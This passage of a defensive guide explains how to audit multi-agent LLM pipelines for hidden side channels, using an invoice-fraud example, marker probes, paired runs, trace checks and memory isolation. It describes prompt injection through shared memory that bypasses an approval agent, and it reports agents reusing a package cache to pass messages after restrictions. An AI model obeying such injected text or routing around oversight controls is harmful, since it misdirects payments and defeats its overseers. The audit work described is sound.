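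### What the rule does not promise

A system can satisfy the rule and still pay a fraudster. If the Checker copies the note about new bank details into its approval, the note reaches the Payer by the permitted route. Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem. Passing the test therefore shows that the Checker has a chance to stop bad content, but the company still has to find out how often it does.

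Another, less obvious gap in the intransitive definition is that it tests whether the Checker acted after the Reader, but not whether the Checker saw what the Reader wrote. Suppose the company reopened its original folder to the Payer, but only for invoices that the Checker had approved. The Reader's saved file would then always come before actions by the Matcher and the Checker, so the purge would keep it, and the Payer could read the whole file without violating the definition. The fraudster's note on invoice 4471 could reach the Payer this way. The matrix would show this path, because the Reader has an M and the Payer has an R for the same file.

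The definition also misses leaks from old notes. It compares two sequences that start from the same state, so a note already in the memory store is present in both and can't make them differ. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* adds a companion property called nonleakage, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can observe actions. For an agent pipeline, a simpler precaution is to treat all its runs as one long sequence that starts with empty stores.

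Finally, Rushby's definition assumes that the same actions always produce the same result, which isn't true of most language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses a version for such systems, in which inputs that an observer can't tell apart must lead to compatible probabilities of each output. The paper's own design for protecting multi-agent systems, Multi-CaMeL, doesn't satisfy this version, because untrusted data can influence which branch of its plan runs, and this changes the visible outputs. Many useful pipelines do the same. If the invoice company sends payments above €5,000 for a second approval, the amount on a supplier's invoice determines which branch runs. The company would probably accept that, so it shouldn't treat every failure of the strict definition as a security problem.

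### Tools that extract the graph from code

Several programs can now build part of the graph automatically. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the workflow from code written for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or ADK. One of its checks, a version of the delete-the-Checker test, removes every human approval step, searches from the start of the workflow, and reports a failure if it can still reach a sensitive tool. The structural checks take about a tenth of a second for a synthetic graph with 5,000 nodes.

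However, Agentproof runs this test on the declared graph, which has node types for tools, models, routers and people but none for a shared store. It would probably pass the invoice company's pipeline if the company configured it to treat the Checker as an approval step, because the graph would contain only the three arrows. It also does not reliably identify approval steps in LangGraph. By default it searches node names for the word "human", so a step called "notify_human" might count as an approval. Xavier and colleagues add that any workflow that changes while it runs needs checking again.

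*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the effective graph by including memory. If one agent writes to a store that another reads, the tool records a path from the first agent through the store to the second. In the paper's example, a research agent that searches the web can hand over to an agent that sends email, and the two share a saved session. AgentFlow records both the handover and the session as ways for information to pass between them.

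They compared AgentFlow with two existing tools on 60 programs from GitHub, 20 for each of three frameworks:

| Tool | Programs analysed | Agents found | Control connections | Data connections | Memory stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 284 | 185 | None | None |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 149 | 352 | None | None |
| AgentFlow | 59 | 738 | 639 | 1,222 | 39 |

The two older tools found which agents could call or hand over to others, but not how data moved between them. An auditor who used either to search for side channels would have found none, even if some existed. AgentFlow's 1,222 data connections include ordinary ones, such as a prompt given to an agent, so most of them may have nothing to do with shared stores. The figures also count only what each tool found, so they can't be used to work out what share of the real connections it missed.

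Wang and colleagues checked accuracy more directly, but for the different task of finding routes from a prompt to a dangerous tool. AgentFlow reported such routes in 238 of 5,399 programs (4.4%). In a sample of 100 reports, 73 were real risks. Another 25 had a real data path to a less dangerous tool, such as one that could only read a database, so the path was real in 98 cases. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine. The causes included tools attached while the program was running and code that developers had written themselves instead of using the framework's functions.

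AgentFlow covers five frameworks, analyses only Python programs, and doesn't examine the code inside tools. The last limit matters a lot for side channels because if "save contact" and "look up supplier" use the same database table, the connection exists only in the tools' code or in a service run by another company.

Of the invoice company's five changes, AgentFlow might detect the CrewAI memory and, if the engineer built it with standard framework functions, the retry route. It would probably miss the other three, so the engineer would have to find them by hand. The shared supplier remarks, the cache in front of the tool server and the merged service account depend on tool code, other teams' programs or settings outside the agents' code.

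Other tools fill in some of these gaps. According to the overview in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), Agent Audit looks for credentials and excessive privileges in Python code and configuration files, and AgentRaft traces calls across tools to find data that agents expose unnecessarily. An auditor could use their output as a first draft of the matrix, then add rows for accounts, deployment settings and outside services.

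The matrix also goes out of date. Parisel recommends recomputing the graph whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change, so the invoice company would have needed a new check after each of its five changes.

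## Auditing the running system: markers, paired runs and traces

The invoice company's matrix shows that text could travel from the Reader to the Payer through the match notes, but not whether it ever does. The matrix may also omit paths that run through tool code or another company's service. Four tests on the running system can help with both problems. An auditor should run them on a test copy of the pipeline with a fake bank, because a successful test may end in a payment.

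The copy should have the same settings as the real system, since small differences can change how often agents use a path. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that gpt-5.4-mini made cross-agent reads in 22 of 30 worlds with reasoning effort set to "none", but in only 7 of 28 with it set to "low". The route to the model also mattered when they sent the same 50 requests directly to OpenAI and through the gateway OpenRouter. Seven or eight of the gateway replies, but none of the direct ones, contained several commands at once, which their software rejected.

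### Placing a marker

A marker is a unique, harmless string that an auditor puts in one place to see where else it turns up. For the invoice company, the auditor could add a random string such as "KESTREL-7Q4M" to the remarks on a test invoice and run the pipeline. The auditor then searches for the string in everything the Payer's model received, including tool results. Each test needs a new string because a copy left over from an earlier test could look like a new leak.

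If the marker turns up in the Payer's context, the auditor also has to search the Checker's messages and the approval record, because the Checker may have passed it on. If the marker appears in neither, it bypassed the Checker. Searching the shared resources as well would show its route, first through the intake folder and then through the match notes.

One such result is enough to show that the path works and that the Payer has read from it. It doesn't show that the Payer would act on what it read. To test that, the auditor can replace the marker with a request to pay a test account at the fake bank.

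The auditor can also test the infrastructure without running any agents, by writing a marker with the Reader's account and trying to read it with the Payer's. This takes almost no effort and shows whether a possible path exists. The test needs two controls. An attempt to read the marker before it is written should fail, and the Reader's account should be able to read its own marker afterwards. Without the second control, the auditor might mistake a failed write for a blocked path.

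A marker that never arrives proves much less than one that does. Agents often paraphrase, and may drop a meaningless string but keep a remark about bank details that seems useful. So the auditor should also try a distinctive fact, such as the name of an invented bank, which is more likely to survive a summary. The Payer might also read the text days later, so the auditor should leave the marker in place and keep searching for it in later runs. Markers can't reveal a path that carries no text, such as the shared lookup quota.

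### Markers between separate containers

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, researchers at Tencent used markers to check whether supposedly independent tests of agents could exchange data. They examined 14 ways of deploying such tests, from 15 public code repositories. The agents in these tests wrote code, used command lines and browsers, operated desktops and phones, or called business software. The researchers read the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five probes on their own machines.

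One probe tested mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that can run each task in its own container using Docker, a common container manager. Docker put two of these containers on the same default network because mini-SWE-agent had not requested separate ones. The researchers used only commands available to an agent to start a small service in the first container, then tried to read from it in the second. The read failed when they had not yet sent anything. They then sent three newly generated markers, and the second container received all three exactly. The containers shared no folder, and the second had no copy of the marker file. When the researchers turned off the second container's network, it could still run commands but could no longer read the markers.

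Harbor, another program for running such tests, also uses Docker but creates a separate network for each session. In Harbor, the sender could read its own marker, but the receiver's request timed out. An auditor who recorded only that each agent had its own container would have treated these two systems as the same.

The researchers describe six of the cases in most detail:

| Software | What separates the runs | Result | Evidence |
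|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Containers, but on one network | Three markers crossed | Probe |
| Harbor | Containers on separate networks | Direct read blocked | Probe |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | Different file names in one workspace | One attempt could overwrite another's results | Probe |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | New data for each trial | The two copies stayed independent | Probe |
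| Inspect | Containers with no network | The settings turn the network off | Code only |
| WebArena, run with BrowserGym and AgentLab | Separate browser sessions, but shared websites and accounts | Candidate path | Code only |

WebArena tests agents on simulated websites. Two agents can use the same website in separate browser sessions, so one may see what the other posted there. The software makes interference less likely by limiting which tasks can run at the same time, but a post that stays on the site could still connect two runs that never overlap. The researchers call this a candidate path because they identified it from the code and did not send a marker through it.

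The probes show what the infrastructure allowed, not what agents would do. No model took part, and the researchers gave the second container the address of the first, so an agent might never find the path. The researchers also chose the cases deliberately, so the results can't show how common such paths are. A test's name is not enough to tell whether a run has such a path, because different teams run the same test on different cloud services, which the researchers did not probe.

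The probe is still worth copying for the invoice company. It takes a few minutes for each pair of containers, and the most important pair is the Reader's and the Payer's. If a marker crosses between them, the matrix needs another row.

### How many runs are enough

A permission or a network setting usually gives the same answer every time, so a few attempts are enough. Tests with agents need many more, because the Payer may read the risky part of the notes only occasionally. If agents use a path in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

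chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If agents use the path in 2% of runs, this gives 2.996 ÷ 0.0202 = 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 runs. With 20 runs, the chance of seeing the path at least once is 33%.

| Share of runs that use the path | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
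| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same calculation also works backwards: if an auditor sees no use of the path in 149 runs, the true rate is probably below about 2%, but it may not be zero. At a company that processes 500 invoices a day, the path could still be used up to ten times a day.

These numbers also hold only if the test detects every use. Suppose the Payer reads the Reader's text in 2% of runs, but the marker survives paraphrasing in only a quarter of those. The auditor would then see the marker in 0.5% of runs and need 598 runs.

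Choosing the right cases usually takes less work than adding runs. If the Payer searches the notes for more information only when a payment reference is missing, the auditor can remove the reference from every test invoice. A path that agents use in 2% of ordinary runs might then appear in most of them. The auditor should also create test cases with expired passwords, exhausted quotas, rejected payments and interrupted runs. Even 3,000 ordinary invoices wouldn't trigger a retry route if none of the payments failed. These tests don't measure how often agents use a path in normal work, so the auditor should report their results separately.

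### Replacing a shared resource with private copies

A marker shows that text arrived, but not whether sharing a resource changes what the system does. To find out, the auditor gives each agent a private copy of the resource, keeps the tools, their descriptions, the prompts and the reply format the same, and compares the results with those from the shared version. When Abrahamsson and colleagues did this with their store, gpt-6-astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 worlds to none.

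Using private copies of the store makes the result much easier to interpret, because the interface stays the same and only the sharing changes. Another version of the experiment removed the store completely, along with the paragraph about it in the prompt and three of the four operations. A change in the results there could have come from the different prompt or from the agents having fewer options.

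The invoice company can't give every agent an empty copy of the match notes, because the Payer needs the payment reference in them and payments would fail without it. The auditor could give the Payer a copy with only the reference. If the Payer then handles some invoices differently, the other text in the notes must have been affecting it.

This test can reveal an effect even if the auditor doesn't know which text to look for. However, it doesn't identify the entry responsible, and the cause might not be one agent reading another's work for information. For example, two agents might have been overwriting each other's entries under the same name, which private copies would also prevent.

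If separating one shared resource changes nothing, another may be carrying the same information. For example, if a supplier's supposed new bank details are in both the match notes and a cache, the Payer can still get them from the cache when only the notes are separated. The auditor can avoid this problem by separating all the shared resources at once and then restoring them one at a time.

A small effect can also go unnoticed. Abrahamsson and colleagues found no joint successes in 50 worlds, but their 95% range still extends to 7%. They also ran the different versions of the experiment one after another, with new random tasks for each. Differences between tasks could not explain a fall from 49 successes to none, but they could explain a fall from five to two. An auditor who expects a small effect should use the same invoices for both versions and alternate between them, in case the model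 or its provider changes during the test.

### Changing only the Reader's input

An auditor can also look for paths through resources that nobody has listed. The auditor runs the pipeline once on each of two test invoices that are identical except for a note about new bank details. Both runs start with identical copies of every store, and the auditor compares what the Payer does. This is a practical version of the comparison in the definition of noninterference.

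The difference between the invoices might reach the Payer legitimately through the Checker, which is supposed to influence the Payer. To rule this out, the auditor can record the Checker's approval from the run without the note and give it to the Payer in both runs. Any effect the note still has on the Payer must then have come by another route.

#### Separating an effect from chance

A model can respond differently to the same input, so a single difference between two runs may be due to chance. One run is enough when the outcome is too specific to be an accident, such as the Payer sending money to an account number that appears only in the note. But if the note seems to make the Payer ask for human help more often, the auditor needs many pairs of runs and a statistical test.

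McNemar's test is suitable for outcomes that either happen or don't. The auditor ignores the pairs in which both runs had the same outcome and counts the rest. Let a be the number of pairs in which the Payer asked for help only with the note, and b the number in which it asked only without it. If the note had no effect, each of these a + b pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed is:

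p = 2 × [C(a + b, 0) + … + C(a + b, m)] ÷ 2^(a + b)

Here m is the smaller of a and b, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and any result above 1 counts as 1. Suppose the auditor runs 40 pairs. In six of them the Payer asks for help only when the note is present, and there are no pairs in which it asks only when the note is absent. Then p = 2 ÷ 2⁶ = 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If there were also two pairs in which the Payer asked only when the note was absent, p would be 0.29, and chance could easily explain the result.

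The Tencent researchers used this test to compare how often models did harm when they inherited unsafe work and when someone asked for the same harm directly. DeepSeek V4 Flash did harm only when it inherited the work in nine of the 20 tasks. There were no tasks where it did harm only when asked directly, so p = 0.004. For Qwen3.8-27B, the counts were two and one (p = 1), which is no evidence that its small increase in harm with inherited work was real.

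Failed runs also complicated the comparison. For a model labelled GPT-5.5, the provider blocked three of 60 runs. The difference was 31.6 percentage points across all the remaining runs, but 27.8 points in the 18 tasks where both runs had finished. An auditor should likewise compare only complete pairs and report how many are missing, because the invoices that make runs fail may be the unusual ones that matter most.

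The auditor should also run some pairs with two identical invoices, to see how much the Payer varies anyway, and decide beforehand which behaviours to compare. With 20 independent comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive can be up to 64% when there are no real effects.

A reliable difference shows that the Reader's input affects the Payer without going through the Checker, even if the route is unknown. The auditor can then look for it with markers or private copies. If there is no difference, the Payer may still have read the note and ignored it. Another wording might change its behavior, or the note might affect only a later invoice. The lack of a difference is therefore weak evidence that no path exists.

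### Comparing traces with the permitted order

The company can't run every real payment twice, but it can record what its agents do and compare the record with its rule. Conformance checking makes this kind of comparison between a log of events and a model of the permitted process. It is a branch of process mining, which studies business processes through their logs. According to *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026), a run conforms if it includes every required operation and none that the model explicitly forbids.

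*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three main groups of techniques. Rule-based techniques test each trace, the record of one run, against statements such as "every payment follows an approval". Token replay follows the trace through a model of the process, moving tokens from step to step, and reports a problem if a token is missing or left over. Alignment finds the smallest number of skipped or extra steps that would explain the differences between the trace and the model of the process.

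These techniques can also produce a fitness score, which measures how closely a trace or a whole log follows the model. Suppose a trace contains Reader, Matcher and Payer, but no Checker. The alignment shows one difference, the missing step. If no steps had matched, there would have been seven differences, from three recorded steps and four expected ones. A common fitness formula therefore gives 1 − 1/7, or 86%. If the other 999 traces that day were perfect, the average would be 99.99%, even though one payment skipped the Checker. The auditor should therefore look at individual violations and not rely on the average.

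All four agents ran in the right order on invoice 4471, so checking their order would not have caught the fraud. The final result may not reveal a problem either. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that applies conformance checking to agents, describes two runs of an agent that answered questions about code. The prompts were identical and both runs produced the same correct answer, but in one the agent had retrieved nothing. *AgentLTL* records each tool call as an event linked to the specific things it concerns, so that software can check the steps as well as the answer.

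To find side channels, the log has to include every read and write of a shared resource. For one invoice, it might look like this:

| Time | Agent | Event | Author of the version read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Reader | Writes the invoice to the intake folder, version 1 | |
| 10:00:09 | Matcher | Reads the invoice, version 1 | Reader |
| 10:00:14 | Matcher | Writes the match notes, version 1 | |
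| 10:00:21 | Checker | Writes the approval, version 1 | |
| 10:00:26 | Payer | Reads the approval, version 1 | Checker |
| 10:00:27 | Payer | Reads the match notes, version 1 | Matcher |

The rule could be that the Payer may read only versions the Checker wrote. The last event breaks this rule, even though the agents ran in the permitted order. The log needs version numbers because another agent could change the approval after the Checker wrote it. If the log recorded only the file's name, the Payer would still appear to have read the Checker's approval.

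The log proves that the Payer used the path, but not that the Reader's text was in the notes. The Matcher had read the invoice before it wrote them, so it might have copied the text. A cautious auditor would treat anything an agent writes after reading the Reader's material as possibly containing some of it. This produces false alarms, which the auditor has to resolve by reading the text.

#### What tracing standards record

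Many companies already collect traces using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. The project has standard names for the details in a span, so that programs from different suppliers can use the same ones. The attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, its list for generative AI, cover some of what an auditor needs:

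| What the auditor wants to know | Standard field |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Agent ID and name |
| Which store or database it used | Data source ID |
| Which documents it retrieved | Each document's ID and relevance score |
| What a tool received and returned | Tool arguments and results |
| Who wrote a retrieved document | None |
| Which version of the document the agent read | None |

Even the available fields may be empty. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span for running an agent must name the operation and the provider. It must also include the agent's ID and the data source where they apply, but the text given to the model is optional. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* likewise says that the contents of prompts, tool calls and tool results are recorded only if a developer chooses to record them. Leaving them out protects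 any personal data or business secrets they contain, but a company that keeps this default can't search its old traces for a marker or a fraudster's account number.

Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June. They now include memory operations, but on 21 August they were still in development and had no official release. In February, the developer nagkumar91 (2026) drafted code for recording how agents use the memory system Mem0. The draft lists fields for a memory's ID, its namespace, the search that found it and optionally its content, but no field for the memory's author.

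An auditor may be able to work out which agent wrote a memory entry by matching the entry's ID with the trace span in which it was saved. This works only if every agent has its own ID and the traces go back far enough. It can also fail when the memory system merges entries, because one entry may then contain text from several agents. Recording the author and version when an agent writes an entry would be simpler and more reliable.

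Traces also contain only the operations the software is set up to record. Wang notes that a gateway records the traffic passing through it, but not an agent's local steps or any calls that go around it. If an engineer uses a script to send 60 invoices straight to the Payer, the orchestrator's traces may look perfect. The auditor should therefore compare the traces with the logs of the bank, the folders and the databases. If a folder's log contains a read that is missing from every agent's trace, some program is using a route the company isn't recording.

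A lack of violations in the traces means only that no recorded operation broke the rules.

### Deciding which paths to examine first

These tests may find far more paths than a company can examine closely. *MESA*, a method from Li and colleagues, ranks connections between agents by the damage each could do and requires no data from real attacks.

MESA calculates eight measures for each connection, six of them from the graph. These six include how many of the shortest routes between agents use the connection, whether there is another route, and how many other connections the agents at each end have. A connection scores higher if many routes depend on it, and lower if its agents have many other connections, because they can compare information from several sources.

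The remaining two measures come from running ordinary tasks. In the removal test, the researchers remove the connection and measure how much the system's accuracy falls. In the masking test, they keep the connection but replace its messages with uninformative filler. Masking shows whether the system depends on the content of the messages or only on receiving them.

The method ranks the connections on each measure from 0 to 1, reverses the ranks where a higher value means less risk, and takes the average:

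score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) ÷ 8

To test the ranking, Li and colleagues replaced the messages on one connection at a time with plausible false information. An attack succeeded if it made the system fail a task that it had otherwise done correctly. The main results come from a customer service system in which five agents decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs:

| How the auditor chooses connections | Successful attacks covered by the top 10% | By the top 20% |
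|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Using the six graph measures | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Using all eight measures | 33.9% | 42.9% |

If the connections had been ranked by the actual results of the attacks, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance, the top 10% would have covered 39.6%. MESA therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over a random choice. The random figure is higher than 10% partly because these networks are small and the method rounds up. For example, the "top 10%" of a four-connection chain is one connection, or 25%.

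The graph alone was little better than chance, so an auditor shouldn't skip the removal and masking tests. The ranking also worked reasonably well when the researchers rebuilt the system in LangGraph, where its correlation with attack success was 0.71 with one model and 0.86 with another.

Li and colleagues then used the ranking to decide where to place a program that checks messages for false claims. Checking the top 20% of connections prevented 32.2% of attacks, almost as many as checking every connection (34.0%). Accuracy on ordinary tasks was also higher, at 93.3% instead of 90.9%. But an attacker who knows which connections have checks can choose others. In tests on three simple networks, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time if the attacker knew only the ranking, and 58.3% if the attacker also knew which two connections had checks. Choosing the two at random from the top four before each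 run reduced the 58.3% to 47.8%.

The method works best when each agent holds different information, as in the customer service system and the invoice pipeline. When Li and colleagues gave every agent the same programming problem or question, false information on one connection did less damage because the agents could notice the contradiction. The customer service tests used only 20 tasks, and the main ranking results come from three small models, so the percentages may differ in a system with stronger models.

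#### Adding the undeclared paths

MESA starts with declared connections, so the path through the match notes can't appear in the ranking until an auditor finds and adds it. Li and colleagues note that tool results and memory also carry security-relevant information and need their own protection.

Once the auditor has added the path, they can use private copies for the removal test and notes with everything except the payment reference blanked out for the masking test. But MESA includes a connection only if an agent used its messages during the sample runs. If the Payer used a path in 2% of runs, 20 sample runs would have a 67% chance of missing it. The auditor would then have to add the path by hand or create the conditions in which the Payer uses it.

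Removal and masking also measure how much normal work depends on a connection, so they can understate the risk of a bypass. The Payer doesn't need the Matcher's remarks about bank details, so hiding them would not make ordinary payments less accurate. The remarks would score as unimportant on both tests, even though a fraudster could use them to redirect a payment. For undeclared paths, the auditor should give more weight to whether an outsider can put text on the path and what the agent at the other end can do.

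Li and colleagues found that messages from the agent that read database records were easier to exploit than those from the agent that dealt with customers, because the other agents treated database reports as facts and were more sceptical about what customers said. A fraudster's claim in the match notes would likewise look like one of the company's own records. The company should therefore examine the match notes before the shared lookup quota, which carries no text.

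## Closing, narrowing or keeping a shared path

The Payer has access to the match notes only to get the payment reference. The company can close this path by having the Matcher send the reference to the Checker, which writes it into the approval record, and then removing the Payer's access to the notes.

The auditor then deletes the Checker from the graph again and searches for a route from the Reader to the Payer. The graph now has seven edges instead of eight, and the only edge into the Payer starts at the Checker, so the search finds none. A small gap remains because suppliers choose their own payment references, and a fraudster could put a sentence there. A plain program should accept only references of, say, up to 20 letters and digits, with no spaces.

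Many paths are harder to close because agents need more of what they carry.

### Separate instances and networks

Giving agents separate copies of a resource is the strongest remedy, because it works regardless of what the agents write or how the model reacts. The company could run the Payer in its own container, with its own storage and a network that accepts connections only from the program that starts the Payer and allows outgoing connections only to the bank. In the Tencent tests, turning off the receiving container's network was enough to stop the markers.

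Separation doesn't stop the Checker from passing on bad content, and it doesn't cover outside services that both agents still use, such as the bank's list of payees. The auditor should also send new markers after each change, because OpenAI's agents were using the company's package cache for messages again within days of the first restrictions.

The main drawback of closing a shared path is that agents can no longer use each other's work. In tests by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents with private stores never completed their joint task. The researchers still advise developers to separate shared state, divide it into namespaces and log its use.

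In less extreme cases, the evidence is mixed on whether removing shared memory hurts performance. In *Learning to Share* (2026), parallel agents with a shared memory that stored only selected steps finished 8.4 minutes faster on average than agents with no memory, and completed more tasks. But *CoMem* (2026) found that ordinary shared memory often did worse than none. On one set of planning problems, agents without memory succeeded 67.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% and 52.8% for two designs with shared memory. The paper attributes this to unverified attempts piling up in the store and agents with different roles becoming more alike. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) similarly found that coding agents did better with separate memories than with a shared one or a mixture of the two, because experience from one role could mislead an agent in another.

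These results are compatible if sharing helps mainly when agents do similar work. The invoice company might therefore benefit from a memory shared by its dozens of Matchers, but would probably gain little by sharing it with the Payer.

*CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) measures both the benefits and the risks of sharing context between agents. It has 800 workflows, averaging about 10 tasks and 18 required handoffs each. Each workflow has a second version in which one agent also receives an item it shouldn't use, such as an outdated result, an unverified one or one that belongs to a different customer. Giving agents more context made the information they needed more available, but could also make them more likely to be misled by the extra item. A system that shares everything may therefore look good in a test that counts only finished tasks.

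### Namespaces and single writers

If the company wants to keep one memory service, it can divide it into namespaces, such as intake, matching and approvals, and let only one agent write to each. If only the Checker can write to the approval record, the record creates three edges instead of the 12 it would create if all four agents could read and write it. The Reader then can't write a false verdict, and no other agent can overwrite the real one by choosing the same key. But the Checker could still copy a fraudster's sentence into the record.

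Two recent designs keep memory private by default and require a decision to share it. *CoMem* moves an agent's experience into the common pool only after validating it. *AgentKernel* (2026) requires explicit permission each time memory is shared, such as a list of recipients or a person's approval, and never shares highly sensitive entries automatically.

Namespaces work only if the software enforces them on every route to the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, which makes MemClaw, but the paper reports several unflattering results.

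One test used four groups of six agents and stored secrets that only one group or one agent should see. In 164 searches that should have found nothing, agents got a secret 72 times (44%), even though each search named the agent's own group as a filter. These searches used a company-wide key, so the filter was the main thing separating the groups. In another test, agents from other groups found nothing in 80 searches, so the 44% may not be typical.

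A low-privilege agent with its own key could still open another group's entry if it knew the entry's ID. MemClaw correctly identified the agent from its key, but the code that fetched entries checked only which company the agent belonged to. The operator fixed this the next day, and in a repeat test the service refused all 36 such requests. The invoice company should therefore use the Payer's account to try to reach the match notes in every way the service offers, including search, ID and export.

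A product may also be unable to enforce the rules a buyer wants. Chris Latimer, head of the memory company Vectorize, says in Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* that most products keep each user's memories separate but can't yet handle team memory or several levels of access.

### Credentials, authors and expiry dates

Namespaces also require the service to identify which agent is calling. Giving each agent its own credential solves the problems that the merged account caused at the bank and in the logs. MemClaw ignores any agent name in a request and uses the identity attached to the key, so the Reader can't gain access by using the Checker's name.

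Separate credentials don't close a path that two agents are each allowed to use. The invoice company had already restored its four accounts when the auditor found the path through the match notes. Credentials also need regular renewal, and the administrator had merged the accounts because a password expired. Automatic renewal would remove that reason to merge them.

Once agents have their own identities, the store can record who wrote each entry and where it came from. This makes damage easier to find but doesn't prevent it. Latimer says that after a poisoning attack, investigators most want to know whether an entry came from an MCP server, a tool's response or someone inside the company.

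Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw's records with 50 chains of four entries, each based on the one before. They traced every chain back to its start and identified the right author at each step, taking a median of 0.29 seconds per entry. However, the test program supplied the links between entries. In the invoice pipeline, the Matcher might save a remark without recording that it came from an invoice. The entry would correctly name the Matcher as its author but would not show the invoice as its source. The software should therefore record what an agent has read, rather than relying on the agent to report it.

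Expiry limits how long an entry can do harm. If the company deletes the match notes after each payment, text from Monday's invoice can't affect Tuesday's payments. Expiry has no effect within a single run. It also has to cover copies, such as those *MemoryDojo* found in the records of later tasks. Links between entries would help the company find and delete these copies.

A correction also has to replace the old entry reliably. When MemClaw accepted two contradictory entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But it rejected 206 of the 400 entries in this test, mostly because they looked like duplicates. The test reused similar wording, which partly explains the rejections, but a real correction may also differ from the old entry by only a few digits. If the Checker corrected a supplier's account number, MemClaw might discard the correction as a duplicate and keep the wrong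 number.

### Filters on reads and writes

A filter examines what passes through a path and blocks or changes anything suspicious. OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard*, an open-source program, sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write. It looks for common prompt-injection wording, leaked secrets and personal data, changes to protected fields, and unusual sizes. The developer sets it to allow, redact, quarantine or block each kind of finding. The program also saves snapshots so that a company can restore the memory to an earlier state.

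Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports the project's own small benchmark, which has 55 cases:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| False alarms on harmless entries | 0 of 15 |
| Median delay | 59 microseconds |
| Prompt injections detected | 100% |
| Changes to protected fields detected | 100% |
| Leaks of sensitive data detected | 83% |
| Unusual sizes detected | 80% |

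Because the test included only 15 harmless entries, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. Two of the missed attacks contained access tokens slightly longer than the pattern the filter looked for. The third was a 58,913-byte file, just below the size limit. The project leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, says attackers can read the published rules and may be able to hide sensitive data by encoding it, splitting it up or using similar-looking characters. Versions with more flexible patterns and machine learning are planned, as are tests against attackers who know the rules.

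For the invoice company, the bigger problem is that a fraudster's note needn't look like an attack. "Our bank details have changed" is normal in business correspondence, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording would probably let it through. Protecting fixed fields is more useful, because if the company stored each supplier's account number as a protected value, the filter would detect any change to it regardless of the note's wording.

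Filters can also protect private data from agents that don't need it. Removing everything sensitive is expensive. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, the *AgentLeak* study found that this lowered task success by 30 to 65 percentage points. The October paper's own filter, called RECONS, first checks whether the particular recipient may have the data:

| Filter | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures that it kept |
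|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | Not applicable |
| Remove all sensitive data | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS gave almost the same protection and kept far more of the useful information. In 95.5% of the remaining disclosures, it had failed to detect the private data, so better rules about recipients would not have helped much. RECONS also needs the recipient's identity. When an agent saves a file in a shared folder, nobody knows yet who will open it, so the company would have to apply RECONS when an agent reads the file.

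### Labels that travel with the data

Access rules control whether an agent may open a file, but not where it sends the contents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares them to a gate and recommends adding information-flow labels, which stay with data as it moves. Unlike a filter, a label doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, so an invoice containing a fraudster's politely worded note gets the same "untrusted" label as every other invoice.

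Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that works this way. Each item has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for whether it is secret. We can write these as (u, s), where u = 1 means untrusted and s = 1 means secret. An invoice is (1, 0), and the supplier's stored bank details are (0, 1). When an agent combines two items, the result gets the stricter value of each label:

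combined label = (max(u₁, u₂), max(s₁, s₂))

Text based on both the invoice and the bank details is therefore labelled (1, 1), meaning untrusted and secret. Before every tool call, the software checks the labels against the tool's rules. These might allow only trusted input to the bank tool and block secrets from an email tool.

#### Why everything becomes untrusted

Labels combine by taking the maximum, so an agent's label can never become less strict as it reads more. Once the Matcher has read an invoice, its context and everything it writes are untrusted. The Checker becomes untrusted when it reads the Matcher's result, and the Payer becomes untrusted when it reads the Checker's approval, so the bank tool now rejects every payment, including legitimate ones.

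Costa and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which planted text is meant to mislead an agent. Adding label checks to an ordinary agent stopped all the attacks, but when there was no attack, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. *AgentKernel* describes the same problem with memory, where combining the labels of a whole session makes most of the session's memory unusable. Its design labels each memory entry separately, so one bad entry doesn't affect the rest.

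#### How a label can become less strict

FIDES avoids some of this drift by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context, so the context remains trusted. It stores the text under a name, such as "invoice_1", and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the name to a tool, and FIDES fills in the text when the tool runs.

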